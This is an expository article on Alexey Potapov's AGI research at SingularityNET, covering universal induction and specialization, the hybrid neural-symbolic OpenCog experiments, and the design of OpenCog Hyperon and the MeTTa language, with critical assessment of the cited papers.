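# Alexey Potapov's work on OpenCog Hyperon and the MeTTa language at SingularityNET

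## OpenCog, SingularityNET and Potapov's 2018 argument about the route to AGI

Alexey Potapov is a computer-vision and machine-learning researcher who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can reach goals across a wide range of environments. In 2018 he joined SingularityNET, an organisation that the American computer scientist Ben Goertzel founded and runs. There he became a main designer of Hyperon, a software framework for building AGI, and of its programming language, MeTTa. Hyperon is a redesign of an older system, OpenCog. Potapov brought to it theoretical ideas he had developed in St Petersburg.

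Potapov earned a diploma in astronomy and mathematics at Saint Petersburg State University in 2002, a doctorate at the Vavilov State Optical Institute in 2005 and a higher doctorate at ITMO University in 2008, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Alexey S. Potapov*. The same biography lists him as principal investigator of AIDEUS, a project aimed at safe AGI. According to The Org's *Alexey Potapov*, he led a computer-vision laboratory at the Vavilov institute from 2005 to 2014 and was a professor at ITMO from 2010 to October 2019. It lists him as Chief AGI Officer at SingularityNET since March 2018, so the ITMO and SingularityNET jobs overlapped for about a year and a half. He probably received that title later, since Underline's *Alexey Potapov*, an undated speaker biography from his time at SingularityNET, describes him as head of the AGI Lab.

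Goertzel's program is older than SingularityNET. Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel* describes SingularityNET as a blockchain-based AI platform company and lists Goertzel as its chief executive and as chairman of both the OpenCog Foundation and the Artificial General Intelligence Society. The program's central idea is "cognitive synergy", in which several kinds of reasoning and learning work on one shared store of knowledge and each helps the others when they would get stuck alone. OpenCog, released as open-source software in January 2008, is the attempt to build this. Potapov worked with Goertzel well before joining the program, editing *Artificial General Intelligence* (2015), the proceedings of that year's AGI conference, with him and Jordi Bieger.

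### OpenCog Classic

The 2008 system is now called OpenCog Classic. Its central component is the Atomspace, which stores facts, rules and programs as connected items, or atoms. Some atoms are nodes, which stand for things such as concepts. Others are links, which join nodes. Unlike an edge in an ordinary graph, a link can join more than two items or join other links. Developers write to the Atomspace and query it in a language named Atomese.

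*Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Potapov, Belikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example to show how OpenCog draws inferences. The Atomspace holds two facts, that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird is an animal. To derive "a sparrow is an animal", a developer writes a BindLink, an atom with two parts. The first part is a template with variables, "X is a Y, and Y is a Z". The second part, "X is a Z", is what the system adds wherever the template fits. The Pattern Matcher then searches the Atomspace for every way of filling in the variables, keeping Y the same in both clauses. Sparrow, bird and animal fit, so the system adds a new link from sparrow to animal.

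Most knowledge is less certain than this, so atoms can carry truth values. The rules for computing them come from Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a logic that Goertzel and colleagues invented. A truth value in PLN has a strength, which is a probability, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence supports that probability. OpenCog's documentation describes the pair as a distribution over distributions. If nine out of ten birds in a sample can fly, the strength is 0.9. It is also 0.9 if nine thousand out of ten thousand can, but the confidence is higher because the true share is much less likely to be far from 0.9.

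Goertzel (2024) points out in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* that PLN's deduction rule uses the probability of each term by itself as well as the strengths of the two sparrow links. Here, the term probabilities are how common birds and animals are among all the things under discussion. Suppose that "a sparrow is a bird" has strength 0.95 and "a bird is an animal" has strength 0.98, and that 5% of things are birds and 20% are animals.

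- If the sparrow is a bird, it is an animal with probability 0.98. This branch contributes 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931.
- If it is not a bird, it may still be an animal. Animals that are not birds make up 0.20 − 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.151 of all things, and non-birds make up 0.95, so the probability is 0.151 / 0.95, or about 0.16. This branch contributes 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008.

The new link gets a strength of about 0.94. The calculation assumes that once we know whether something is a bird, learning that it is a sparrow doesn't change how likely it is to be an animal. Another component, the Unified Rule Engine, chains such steps into longer arguments, working either forward from known premises or backward from a question to the premises that would settle it.

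### Universal induction

In March 2018, Potapov gave a talk at the OpenTalks.AI conference in Moscow that placed OpenCog in a much wider context. In the slides, *Universality and efficient inference* (Potapov, 2018), he surveys five approaches to AI and looks for the key to AGI among them. He starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments with limited knowledge and resources, a definition he credits to Goertzel, Pei Wang and Marcus Hutter, among others. He proposes to take this definition seriously and ask what each approach has done to address it.

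Universal induction takes "wide range" most literally, as learning that could in principle find any computable regularity in data. Ray Solomonoff set out the theory in 1964. His method assumes that some unknown program produced the data seen so far, and gives every possible program of length l bits a prior weight of 2^-l. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The method then discards the programs whose output disagrees with the data and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. If only these two programs remain, and the short one predicts a 1 while the long one predicts a 0, the method gives the 1 a probability of 1024/1025, or 99.9%.

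Solomonoff induction can learn any computable pattern, because some program outputs that pattern and every program has some weight. Potapov's slides include a theorem that limits the total prediction error. If the shortest description of a source of bits is K bits long, the expected squared errors of the predictions over an endless sequence add up to at most K × (ln 2)/2, or about 347 when K = 1,000. He adds that the "no free lunch theorem" does not apply here. That theorem shows that no learning method beats any other on average when all problems count equally, and under Solomonoff's weights they do not.

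Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They let an agent act in every computable environment, take the total reward V that it can expect in each, and add up the results with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^-K(environment) × V(agent, environment)

K is again the length of the shortest program, this time one that describes the environment. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none in the others. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's predictions with a search through all possible future actions, has the highest possible score.

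Nobody can run AIXI or Solomonoff's method. No algorithm computes K, because a short program that is still running might eventually print the right data, and there is no general way to tell whether it will. Leonid Levin got around this by penalising programs for their running time, but his search takes too long to be practical. Its number of steps is proportional to 2^l times the running time of the program it is looking for, where l is that program's length in bits. For a program of just 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30, so a machine that tested a billion candidates a second would need some 40 trillion years.

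### The claim and the verdicts

Potapov's main claim in the talk is that an approach that does not even try to address efficient universal induction in mathematical or technical terms is "most likely doomed to result in yet another narrow AI". He compares such approaches to the clockwork automata of the nineteenth century, each of which embodied a single procedure. Computers replaced them only after mathematicians had the idea of a universal machine. The analogy goes back to *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues, 2012), which concludes more strongly that no combination of non-universal cognitive functions will add up to universal intelligence.

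Potapov criticizes deep learning as it stood in early 2018. He calls its models Turing-incomplete, meaning that they cannot represent every computable regularity. He lists weak generalization, a need for large training sets, vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool the network), and poor high-level reasoning and planning. But he also sees an "apparent trend towards universal induction", because researchers had begun to attach external memory to neural networks and train the combination to carry out algorithms, as in DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer. He still thinks gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which these networks learn, is not enough to learn algorithms. The weaknesses he listed look very different now that large language models exist.

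Probabilistic programming comes closer to what Potapov wants. A programmer writes a program that makes random choices, then uses an inference engine to find which choices would have produced the observed data. If the program itself generates random programs, the engine is in effect doing universal induction. But the engine usually relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes one random choice at a time and keeps or rejects the change according to how well the result fits the data. Potapov concludes that this method does not scale.

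Potapov discusses Sigma, a cognitive architecture that Paul Rosenbloom and colleagues built on a single kind of probabilistic graph. Cognitive architectures are designs for a whole mind, with parts for memory, perception, planning and so on. He calls Sigma "cool" and then asks which problems it can solve. He had described a dilemma for such architectures two years earlier, in *A Step from Probabilistic Programming to Cognitive Architectures* (2016). Those with one uniform representation are elegant but limited in what they can express. Architectures with general representations and many inference strategies, such as OpenCog, can express far more, but their parts are hard to fit together.

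### Does the conclusion follow?

The 2012 version of the argument, that non-universal parts can never make a universal whole, is false as a general statement about computation. A finite-state controller is not universal and neither is a blank tape, but together they make a Turing machine. Potapov's own interest in neural networks with external memory depends on this. A narrower claim does hold. If every learning method in a system searches a restricted space of models, and nothing in the way they are connected enlarges that space, the system will be unable to learn some regularities.

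The 2018 version has a different weakness. It concerns what researchers try to do ("doesn't even try"), but generality is a property of the system they build. Evolution produced humans without any mathematics of induction. Potapov and colleagues nearly concede this when they describe evolution as an efficient search that optimises itself, though they add that AGI research has to go much faster. A theory of induction may well be the quicker way, which is a reason to work on it. But that doesn't show that everyone who ignores it will end up with narrow AI, so Potapov's claim depends heavily on its qualifier, "most likely".

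Potapov himself notes that critics of AIXI say it has nothing to do with natural intelligence, "which is not that universal". If they are right, his argument is seriously weakened, because his definition requires only a wide range of environments. Human beings are the standard example of general intelligence, and if they manage with a broad but incomplete set of models, a machine might too. The slides contain no reply, but the 2012 paper argues that natural perception can learn stimuli with almost arbitrary regularities, while it was easy to find stimuli that any machine-vision system of the time could not learn. This is only partly convincing. People are universal in the sense that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, given enough patience, but they are poor at working out an unknown algorithm from its output. For example, nobody can see the short program behind a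 good pseudo-random number generator by looking at the digits it produces.

The same example shows that the goal itself has a limit. Modern encryption relies on short, fast programs that turn a secret key into bits that no fast method should be able to predict. If such encryption is secure, no method can be both efficient and universal, even over data that took little computation to produce. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) constructs an efficient universal predictor for sequences that randomized machines can generate efficiently, but only under an assumption about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, a version of K that counts only programs that finish quickly. One can also accept the definition of intelligence and still reject the 2^-l weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and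 good decisions in many environments, but objects to their reliance on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits.

Potapov does not expect any single method to be fast on every problem. In the 2016 paper he writes that an interpreter with efficient and general inference built in would already have to be a mature AGI. He asks how a system could start from a slow general method and make fast ones for the problems it encounters.

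### Specialization

One known way to speed up universal induction is to choose a programming language in which useful programs are short, which Potapov and his regular co-author Sergey Rodionov explored in *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013). Another is to replace blind enumeration with a better search. In his 2018 slides, Potapov lists these methods and concludes that they are "still not enough". His preferred remedy is specialization, which turns a general program into a faster one by fixing some of its inputs in advance.

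A program can raise x to the power n by looping n times. If n is always 2, a specializer can replace the loop with x × x. An interpreter is a program with two inputs, another program and the data to run it on. Specializing the interpreter with the first input fixed produces a fast, compiled version of that other program. The specializer also has two inputs, a general program and the value to fix. Applying the specializer to itself, with the interpreter as the fixed value, produces a compiler.

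Potapov and Rodionov carried this over to learning in "Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization". The paper appeared in the AGI-14 proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), edited by Goertzel, Laurent Orseau and Javier Snaider. A universal learner also takes two inputs, a model of how some kind of data arises and a piece of data to explain. Specializing the learner to a fixed model should produce a program that goes from data to explanation without searching. On this view, a narrow machine-learning method, such as a filter that finds edges in images, is a specialized universal learner that a person wrote by hand.

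In the experiments, they gave a search program sets of strings with something in common. The baseline searched for one shared decoder and a separate short code for each string. The alternative searched for a decoder and an encoder together, and the encoder then produced the codes without further search. With 40-bit codes and a 20-bit encoder, this replaces about a trillion trials per string with about a million for the whole set, for each decoder considered.

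The paired search found the mirror symmetry in strings such as 159951 and 248842, and the repeated digit in strings whose third and fourth symbols agree. The baseline found neither. It also failed to find the best description of ten copies of 11100101, settling on a shared part, 1110, with the remainder 0101 stored ten times. It could not improve on this because lengthening the shared part by one symbol would have invalidated all ten codes at once. But the paired search also failed on some simple sets, such as six-digit strings whose first and last digits agree, and Potapov and Rodionov call the result "far from efficient universal induction". A larger gap is that the experiments used no specializer. The program searched for the encoder directly, and the theory only describes what a specializer would have produced. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that standard specialization techniques guarantee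 at most a linear speed-up, while the problem is exponential.

Many problems have no direct route from question to answer, so some search has to remain. In their AGI-17 paper, *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover*, Potapov and Rodionov (2018) combined search with a trained neural network. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines pairs of them into new candidates (the crossover step) and retains the best. Crossover normally takes no account of the problem being solved. They replaced it with a neural network that received two candidates and the numbers defining the problem, and compared this method with an ordinary genetic algorithm, random guessing, and a network trained to output the answer directly.

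| Task | Network that answers directly | Genetic algorithm with trained crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising quadratic functions of five variables | Good but imperfect answers | Faster and more precise than the ordinary genetic algorithm |
| Solving five linear equations | Failed to learn a good mapping | Solved in a few rounds, though with slightly less precise final answers on average |

Partial specialization clearly beat complete specialization on linear equations, which supports the main point, but two further checks weaken it. Neither network worked well on problems outside the range of its training data. The minimum of ax² + bx lies at −b/(2a), and the networks had memorised and interpolated values of this formula without learning to divide. When Potapov and Rodionov gave the network one parent instead of two, performance hardly changed, so combining solutions, which is the whole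 purpose of crossover, had contributed little. The problems were also small and easy to solve by other means, and the training relied on this, since the network learned from candidates close to the known answers.

### The proposal to extend OpenCog

Potapov ends the talk by proposing a probabilistic programming language that can express both models that generate data and models that infer explanations directly from it. Its interpreter would be able to examine and steer its own inference, and a cognitive architecture around the language would manage the specialized models as the system learns them. OpenCog was a natural candidate because its knowledge representation, the Atomspace, is Turing-complete and can hold any program. He calls the combination "OpenCoggy probabilistic programming". It also includes deep learning models and "inference meta-learning", in which the system learns from earlier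 inferences how to direct later ones. Work on the deep-learning part came first and included an image-retrieval system.

Most of this is already in the three-page paper of 2016, which Potapov wrote before he joined SingularityNET. Its main example is a program that picks a random integer x from 0 to 9 and requires that x + 5 = 10. A basic probabilistic language keeps guessing until it hits 5. A small child might do the same, Potapov remarks, but someone who knows arithmetic would not. So he proposes to store the arithmetic as a fact, in OpenCog's style:

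`(equivalence (= (+ $A $B) $C) (= $A (- $C $B)))`

Pattern matching lines up x + 5 = 10 with the left-hand side, so A is x, B is 5 and C is 10. The right-hand side then gives x = 10 − 5 without any guessing. For this to work, the program itself has to be stored in something like the Atomspace, where the matcher can access it. MeTTa later adopted the same principle.

The paper also replaces hand-written probabilities with stored knowledge. Suppose the system stores the facts that real numbers and integers are numbers, and that pi and draws from a bell curve are real numbers. To generate a number, it first picks a kind and then an instance of that kind, so with equal weights on all the links, pi comes up one time in four. The weights could change with context, as truth values do in OpenCog. Potapov left open the harder problem of how to choose which rules to try, since rules like the one above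 multiply quickly. He asked whether knowledge should guide the matching too, and what a system would have to add to represent that knowledge.

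## Joining neural networks to OpenCog, 2018–2019

At SingularityNET, Potapov began with the deep-learning part of his proposal. Neural networks had become good at recognising objects in images but could not easily combine the results with stored facts and chains of reasoning, which were OpenCog's strengths. His team published three ways of joining the two. In the earliest, the network finished running before OpenCog started. In the last, OpenCog chose which networks to run, and errors in its conclusions could be used to train those networks.

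### Searching video

*Semantic Image Retrieval by Uniting Deep Neural Networks and Cognitive Architectures* (Potapov, Zhdanov and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that finds video frames matching a description such as "a person inside a car". Two of the paper's six authors worked at Cisco. A neural network called YOLOv2 draws a labelled box around every object it recognises in each frame. It was trained to recognise 80 kinds of object using COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. The system then records each box in the Atomspace, OpenCog's store of knowledge, with its label, coordinates and frame.

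Given a template for a person and a car, the pattern matcher looks for a box labelled "person" and a box labelled "car" in the same frame. Spatial relations also need arithmetic. If positions are measured in pixels from the left edge of the image, a car whose box starts at 300 is to the right of a person whose box ends at 220, because 300 is greater than 220. When a pair of boxes passes this test, a rule adds the fact "RightTo" for that pair to the Atomspace.

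The printed code for this rule mistakenly labels both edges "Left". Taken literally, it would count a car that spans 300 to 500 as being right of a person who spans 250 to 400, even though they overlap. The variable names, `$Left1` and `$Right2`, show that the intended test compares one box's left edge with the other's right edge.

Similar rules can define "inside" or "on top of". With backward chaining, OpenCog starts from the query. Given "a vase on a table", it finds the rule that concludes "on" and then looks for boxes that satisfy the rule's conditions, so it can ignore everything except vases and tables. OpenCog could also use forward chaining, which applies all the rules to every pair of boxes in advance, but a frame with ten boxes has 90 ordered pairs to test for each relation, and most of the results would be irrelevant to any particular query.

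To choose a detector, the team ran YOLOv2 and another network, Deformable R-FCN, on the same video and watched the results side by side, without counting either network's errors. Deformable R-FCN made fewer labelling errors but found fewer objects, and it often drew several boxes around one object. YOLOv2 found more of the things a user might search for, such as furniture and clothing. The team preferred YOLOv2 but warned that its errors make it unusable in some cases.

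The evidence for the whole system is just as informal. The paper shows frames that the system retrieved correctly for four queries: a person inside a car, a person to the left of a car, a person with a tie and a person with a backpack. Each query involves two objects, and the team had not yet tried queries with more. The paper also shows failures. In one frame, YOLOv2 detected a backpack that was not there. In another, it placed the box for a vase inside the box for the flowers, so a normal query would miss the frame. The paper gives no figures for how many of the retrieved frames were correct or how many suitable frames the system missed.

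Potapov and his co-authors call the approach "quite practical". The evidence supports this only in the sense that the two programs work together and a developer can add a new relation by writing a rule, without collecting new training images. The rules are also cruder than the English words they stand for. The rule for "with" probably checks little more than whether two boxes overlap, in which case someone walking past a backpack on a bench counts as a person with a backpack. The system could have used OpenCog's truth values to represent this uncertainty and the detector's confidence in its labels, but it did not.

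The paper argued for a hybrid partly because of the state of neural networks at the time. It described a purely neural system that maps between images and language as "still not too practical" for retrieval. Models trained on both images and text can now search photo collections from a typed phrase, and general-purpose chatbots can answer questions about the objects in a picture and how they are arranged, without a developer having to write a template or define "with" for either use.

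### From labelled boxes to questions

The authors call this a "loose integration", and Potapov soon explained why he wanted a tighter one. In *Enabling Cognitive Visual Question Answering* (Potapov, 2018), he gives the example of someone asking Sophia, a humanoid robot that sometimes ran on OpenCog, whether it is raining. A list of labelled objects may well lack the answer. He concludes that such lists can be useful for retrieval but are not enough to answer arbitrary questions about a scene.

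He had set out the problem more fully that May on OpenCog's mailing list, in *OpenCog, DNNs, PPLs* (Potapov, 2018). Suppose someone asks the colour of the dress worn by the girl to the left of a man in a blue coat. The picture contains too many objects and properties for a network to feasibly describe the colour, shape, pose and texture of everything before the pattern matcher looks for the answer. Potapov argues that the question should instead guide how the system looks at the image. Asked for the rightmost object, for example, it should start from the right-hand border instead of cataloguing the whole scene.

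A loose link does not allow this, because information flows only from the network to OpenCog. It also prevents the two from learning together. Potapov traced part of the difficulty to the way OpenCog stores data:

- Atoms are permanent, unique and searchable, but slow to create. There is only one atom for the number 0.3, and nothing can change it into 0.5.
- Values, such as truth values, are quick to create and change, but the pattern matcher cannot search them.

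A neural network's activity changes constantly, so it belongs in values, but Potapov also wanted to search it for patterns. Goertzel replied that the matcher could in principle examine values as it followed links between atoms, although the code did not do this. Nil Geisweiller, another OpenCog developer, suggested new kinds of link for reading and changing values. These links would let OpenCog reason about values, though he did not expect them to make the matcher faster at first.

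### Learning through a chain of inferences

The work on differentiable PLN addressed joint learning. PLN is OpenCog's logic for uncertain statements. Each of its inference rules has a formula that calculates a conclusion's truth value from those of its premises. Potapov and colleagues made it possible for the system to work backwards from a wrong conclusion, calculating how much each premise contributed to the error and adjusting that premise.

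Neural networks learn in the same way, and the team used an existing library, PyTorch, for this. PyTorch stores numbers in arrays called tensors and records every operation on them. It then works back through the record to calculate how a small change in each number would affect the final error. OpenCog's truth values were not tensors. A formula could convert them to tensors and back, but this would break the record between one inference and the next, and PyTorch could not trace the error back past the break. So the team stored the tensors themselves as truth values and rewrote the formulas as PyTorch operations. PyTorch suited the task because it builds its record during the calculation, and OpenCog's rule engine selects which rules to chain as it runs.

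Their example is modus ponens, the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B". With probabilities, the formula is:

P(B) = P(B|A) P(A) + P(B|not A) P(not A)

Let A be "this fruit is an apple" and B "this fruit is green". Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.9 that an apple is green, 0.8 that this fruit is an apple, and 0.2 that another kind of fruit is green. Then P(B) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

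Suppose the fruit is green, so 0.76 was too low. A small increase in P(B|A) raises the answer by 0.8 times that amount, but the same increase in P(B|not A) raises it by only 0.2 times that amount. Gradient descent therefore moves the belief about apples four times as far as the belief about other fruit. If it raises 0.9 to 0.910, it raises 0.2 to 0.2025, and the new answer is about 0.769. In a longer chain, PyTorch multiplies such factors, one for each step, to find how far to move each premise.

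In the experiment, the team generated apples and bananas and gave each one a colour at random, with probabilities that OpenCog did not know. OpenCog knew which fruits were apples, so P(A) was 1 and the formula reduced to P(B) = P(B|A). The system inferred the colour of each fruit, compared its answer with the true colour and adjusted P(B|A) to reduce the total error. If n1 apples are green and n0 are not, and P stands for P(B|A), this error is:

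Loss = −[n1 log P + n0 log(1 − P)]

The paper's version omits the minus sign and at one point has 1 − log P instead of log(1 − P), but its final result is correct. If 70 of 100 apples are green, the loss is lowest where 70/P = 30/(1 − P), which gives P = 0.7. In general, the loss is lowest at P = n1/(n0 + n1), the share of green apples in the training data.

The team acknowledges that anyone could get 0.7 by counting. It argues that a conclusion may depend on many inferences in a row, and it would rather not work out an equation for the best truth values by hand in each such case. Gradient descent finds them automatically. This is a good reason to want the method, but the experiment has only one inference. The team also left out the confidence part of PLN's truth values.

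The formulas can be learned as well. The team replaced the formula for modus ponens with one that has four adjustable weights:

P(B) ≈ σ(w0 P(A) P(B|A) + w1 P(A) + w2 P(B|A) + w3)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, because training could otherwise produce probabilities outside that range. When the team supplied the correct truth values, gradient descent found weights that approximated the original formula well, though the team does not report how closely. The new formula has no input for P(B|not A), so it can approximate the original only where that probability stays roughly constant.

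When the system learns the formula and the truth values at the same time, the values it learns may not be the actual probabilities. If 70% of apples are green, for example, the system might store 0.49 as the truth value and learn a formula that takes the square root. Every conclusion would be correct, but 0.49 would not be the probability that an apple is green, and any other rule that used the number would give wrong results. This is a serious problem in OpenCog, where different reasoning methods are supposed to share one store of knowledge. The team partly addresses it by supplying some of the true probabilities during training, so that the formula has to treat them correctly. They add that a "more principled" way to preserve the meaning of the values may be desirable, but they do not have one.

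### Networks as part of the query

The companion paper, *Cognitive Module Networks for Grounded Reasoning* (Potapov, Belikov and colleagues, 2019), replaces individual numbers in the chain with whole neural networks. OpenCog calls a network whenever it has to check whether something is true of an image. To find out whether a picture contains a fat zebra, it goes through the boxes in the picture and runs two classifiers on each, one for "zebra" and one for "fat". This avoids computing every property of every object first, which Potapov had objected to in the earlier system.

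They built on neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling small networks that each do one job. *Learning to Reason* (2017) gives the example of checking whether a picture has as many balls as boxes by finding the balls, finding the boxes, counting both and comparing the counts. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues had developed a model of this kind, TbD, in *Transparency by Design* (2018). Its modules pass on attention maps, which mark the relevant parts of the image, so a person can see what each step has picked out. The model answered 99.1% of questions correctly on CLEVR, a test that uses computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

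To answer "What color is the cylinder?", TbD runs a module that finds cylinders and then a module that reads off the colour of the marked region. A purpose-built program calls the modules in order. Potapov's team replaced this program with OpenCog, but recognised that they would gain little if OpenCog merely made the same calls. So they turned the question into a search for an unknown X that meets three conditions:

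- X is a colour.
- The module for "cylinder" finds something.
- The module for X finds something.

The Atomspace holds facts such as "red is a color", and the pattern matcher tries the colours one after another. The colour module must be applied only where the cylinder module found something. Otherwise a scene with a blue cylinder and a red cube would give "red" as well as "blue". The paper's explanation refers to a single final attention map, which would solve the problem, but the printed query runs both modules on the image and does not show how one module's map reaches the next. The zebra query avoids this problem because both of its tests apply to the same box. The search also takes more computation than TbD's method, because CLEVR has eight colours and OpenCog may have to run eight colour modules where TbD runs one.

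In return, OpenCog can use general knowledge to choose which module to call. If asked which object the green pyramid is to the left of, people would probably find the pyramid first and then look to its right. If the Atomspace contains the rule that X is left of Y whenever Y is right of X, OpenCog could do the same by calling the "right" module instead of the "left" one. TbD's program has no such rule. The paper says the design makes this possible but reports no test of it.

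The networks can also learn from OpenCog's conclusions, because the tensor truth values from the PLN work carry the error back into the networks' weights. The team illustrates this with an example from DeepProbLog, an earlier system that combines neural networks with logic. The input is two handwritten digits, and the only label is their sum, 7. Eight pairs fit, from 0 and 7 to 7 and 0. If the network gives a probability of 0.6 that the first digit is a 3 and 0.5 that the second is a 4, that pair contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the probability that the sum is 7. Training raises the total probability over all eight pairs. One sum leaves the digits ambiguous, but training on many different sums can teach the network to tell them apart without labels for individual digits.

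The paper reports that the team rebuilt both TbD and the digit example in OpenCog. It gives no scores or running times for these versions, so the 99.1% is the original TbD model's score. If OpenCog calls the same trained modules in the same order, its answers should match TbD's, but the version that searches for X works differently and would need to be tested separately. The team criticises DeepProbLog because its applications are mostly "toy problems", but the team's own digit example is one of those problems, and its other example uses artificial scenes.

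They add that their approach applies naturally to COCO VQA, a collection of questions about real photographs, but the paper shows no results on it. A network that TbD already used could translate CLEVR's questions into queries, but it did not work for COCO VQA's. OpenCog's own language parser could handle those questions, although they say it had limitations.

In *AI for Theorem-Proving 2019*, Goertzel credits Potapov's team with this line of work (Goertzel, 2019). He and Geisweiller were studying a related problem, how a system can learn from past inferences to make better ones, and used the team's visual work as one of their test cases.

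### Why the combination was slow

Potapov had raised the issue of running times on the mailing list in March 2018, though the retrieval paper does not mention them. His team was searching for pairs of boxes in the same frame, one higher than the other. They expected the search time to grow in proportion to the number of frames, but it grew with the square of that number and became "unrealistically large for a one-minute video".

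This was because the pattern matcher also compared boxes from different frames. If a one-minute video has 1,500 frames with ten boxes in each, comparing each box with the others in its frame takes 135,000 tests, while comparing each box with every other box in the video takes about 225 million.

Arithmetic was also slow. In *Re: Pattern Matching performance*, Linas Vepstas (2018), who wrote the pattern matcher, explained that the Atomspace was designed for storing knowledge over the long term. He estimated that adding two numbers stored as atoms might be thousands or even millions of times slower than ordinary arithmetic. Nobody had tried to use the matcher on numerical data before. OpenCog had a separate component for indexing positions in space, but it was rudimentary and the matcher could not use it.

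Potapov saw a deeper problem in that pattern matching of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. He argued that a fixed algorithm for such a problem "cannot be a basis for intelligence". Vepstas objected that NP-complete problems often have easy cases. Programs that check the design of computer processors handle 2^192 possibilities in a fraction of a second, because they can rule out most of them without checking each one. Goertzel took a middle position, saying that a fixed algorithm for problems of limited size might still form part of an intelligent system.

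Vepstas was right about the video query, which is easy for a program that goes through the frames one at a time. But the matcher had failed to find that method by itself, which supports Potapov's wider point. One remedy he suggested was a specializer that would take the general matcher and a particular query and produce a program that worked this way for that query. He had applied the same idea to universal induction in 2014.

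Goertzel later described the attempt to connect OpenCog to PyTorch as a turning point. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), he recalls that Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected the two systems but that the result was inefficient. OpenCog was "considerably slower than modern neural network frameworks", especially when those frameworks ran on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of similar calculations at once. Goertzel gives no measurements, but much of the delay probably came from OpenCog's search for rules and matches, since PyTorch handled the arithmetic in the 2019 systems.

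Other hybrids have had the same trouble. *Hybrid Learners Do Not Forget* (2025) describes a neural network combined with a symbolic reasoner for recognising sketches. The reasoner was much slower both to train and to use, and the paper suggests this is because it runs its steps in sequence while the network runs in parallel. In *Tensor logic* (2026), Domingos blames libraries such as PyTorch, which he argues lack support for automated reasoning despite researchers' years of "hacky attempts" to add it. He proposes a new programming language that supports both neural networks and automated reasoning.

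Potapov and his colleagues came to a similar conclusion several years earlier. Goertzel calls the slow link to PyTorch "a meaningful part" of what led to Hyperon, alongside OpenCog's general problems with scale and ease of use. By about 2020, several OpenCog developers were considering rebuilding the system almost from scratch. The rebuilt system would have a new language, with grounded atoms that wrap outside code or data and connect the system to neural networks.

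## The design of Hyperon and the MeTTa language, 2020–2023

In April 2021, Goertzel told OpenCog's mailing list that Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov were leading the work on Hyperon. In *AGI Discussion Forum* (Goertzel, 2021), he outlined a plan for an Atomspace that could spread over many machines and a language, then known as "Atomese 2", which became MeTTa (short for Meta Type Talk). The team already had a prototype but had not decided how much of OpenCog's code to keep.

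### The argument over rebuilding

In the same thread, Vepstas warned that rewriting software from scratch is usually a "dire mistake", and that most of the exceptions run years late. Goertzel replied that several projects had reached the limits of OpenCog's memory and speed, and that a store of biomedical facts, for example, held only a small part of what the team wanted to put in it. Vepstas answered that nobody had reported these problems to him, and he blamed the projects' algorithms. He had made the biomedical program twenty times faster by restructuring its code, without changing the Atomspace. Goertzel pointed out that neural networks had also performed poorly in the 1980s and 1990s, then succeeded on better hardware with much the same algorithms.

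Vepstas's twentyfold gain shows that at least some of the slowness came from outside the Atomspace. His later figures support Goertzel on memory. Replying to a user in *OpenCog Hyperon status?* (Ivan V., 2023), he estimated that FlyBase, a fruit-fly genetics database with 460 million rows, would take up 680 gigabytes in the old Atomspace. Michael Duncan, who managed the biomedical project, said this was too large for the available machines. But Vepstas also said that OpenCog could already load only the rows in use and drop the least recently used ones, so a shortage of memory did not by itself require a rewrite.

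Hyperon's solution was a distributed Atomspace, which André Senna designed. By October 2023, a trial version held 300 million atoms on five servers, about a quarter of what FlyBase would need by Vepstas's count. Senna called its response times "encouraging" but gave no figures.

Besides a faster link to PyTorch, the developers wanted to separate searching from other operations. OpenCog's pattern matcher had gradually gained the ability to run calculations and change the Atomspace during a search. In Hyperon, the matcher mainly searches, and a language built around it handles calculations and changes to the Atomspace.

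### Who did what

Potapov wrote the early MeTTa specification. Goertzel announced it in *Meta Type Talk (Hyperon) language description online* (Goertzel, 2021), the day before Potapov was due to present the language at the AGI-21 conference. In December, Goertzel called it "Alexey's prior MeTTa spec document" in *MeTTa, multigraph rewriting, (infinity,1)-topos etc* (Goertzel, 2021). Goertzel and colleagues name Potapov and Bogdanov as the core MeTTa developers.

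Goertzel supplied much of the surrounding theory. While the specification explains MeTTa mainly through examples, his *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (Goertzel, 2021) outlines how to describe the language mathematically, as a set of rules for rewriting a metagraph. Greg Meredith, chief executive of the software company F1R3FLY.io, led the work on a full formal semantics, which resulted in *Meta-MeTTa* (Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues, 2023). The paper is meant to show developers what a correct MeTTa interpreter must do. Meredith collaborated with Potapov and Bogdanov, but Potapov is not one of the paper's four authors.

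### Potapov's case for a new language

Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages. Too many, he recalls, found after 30 years that they had spent their careers on the language instead of on AGI. The 2023 paper by Goertzel and colleagues includes Potapov's case for inventing one anyway.

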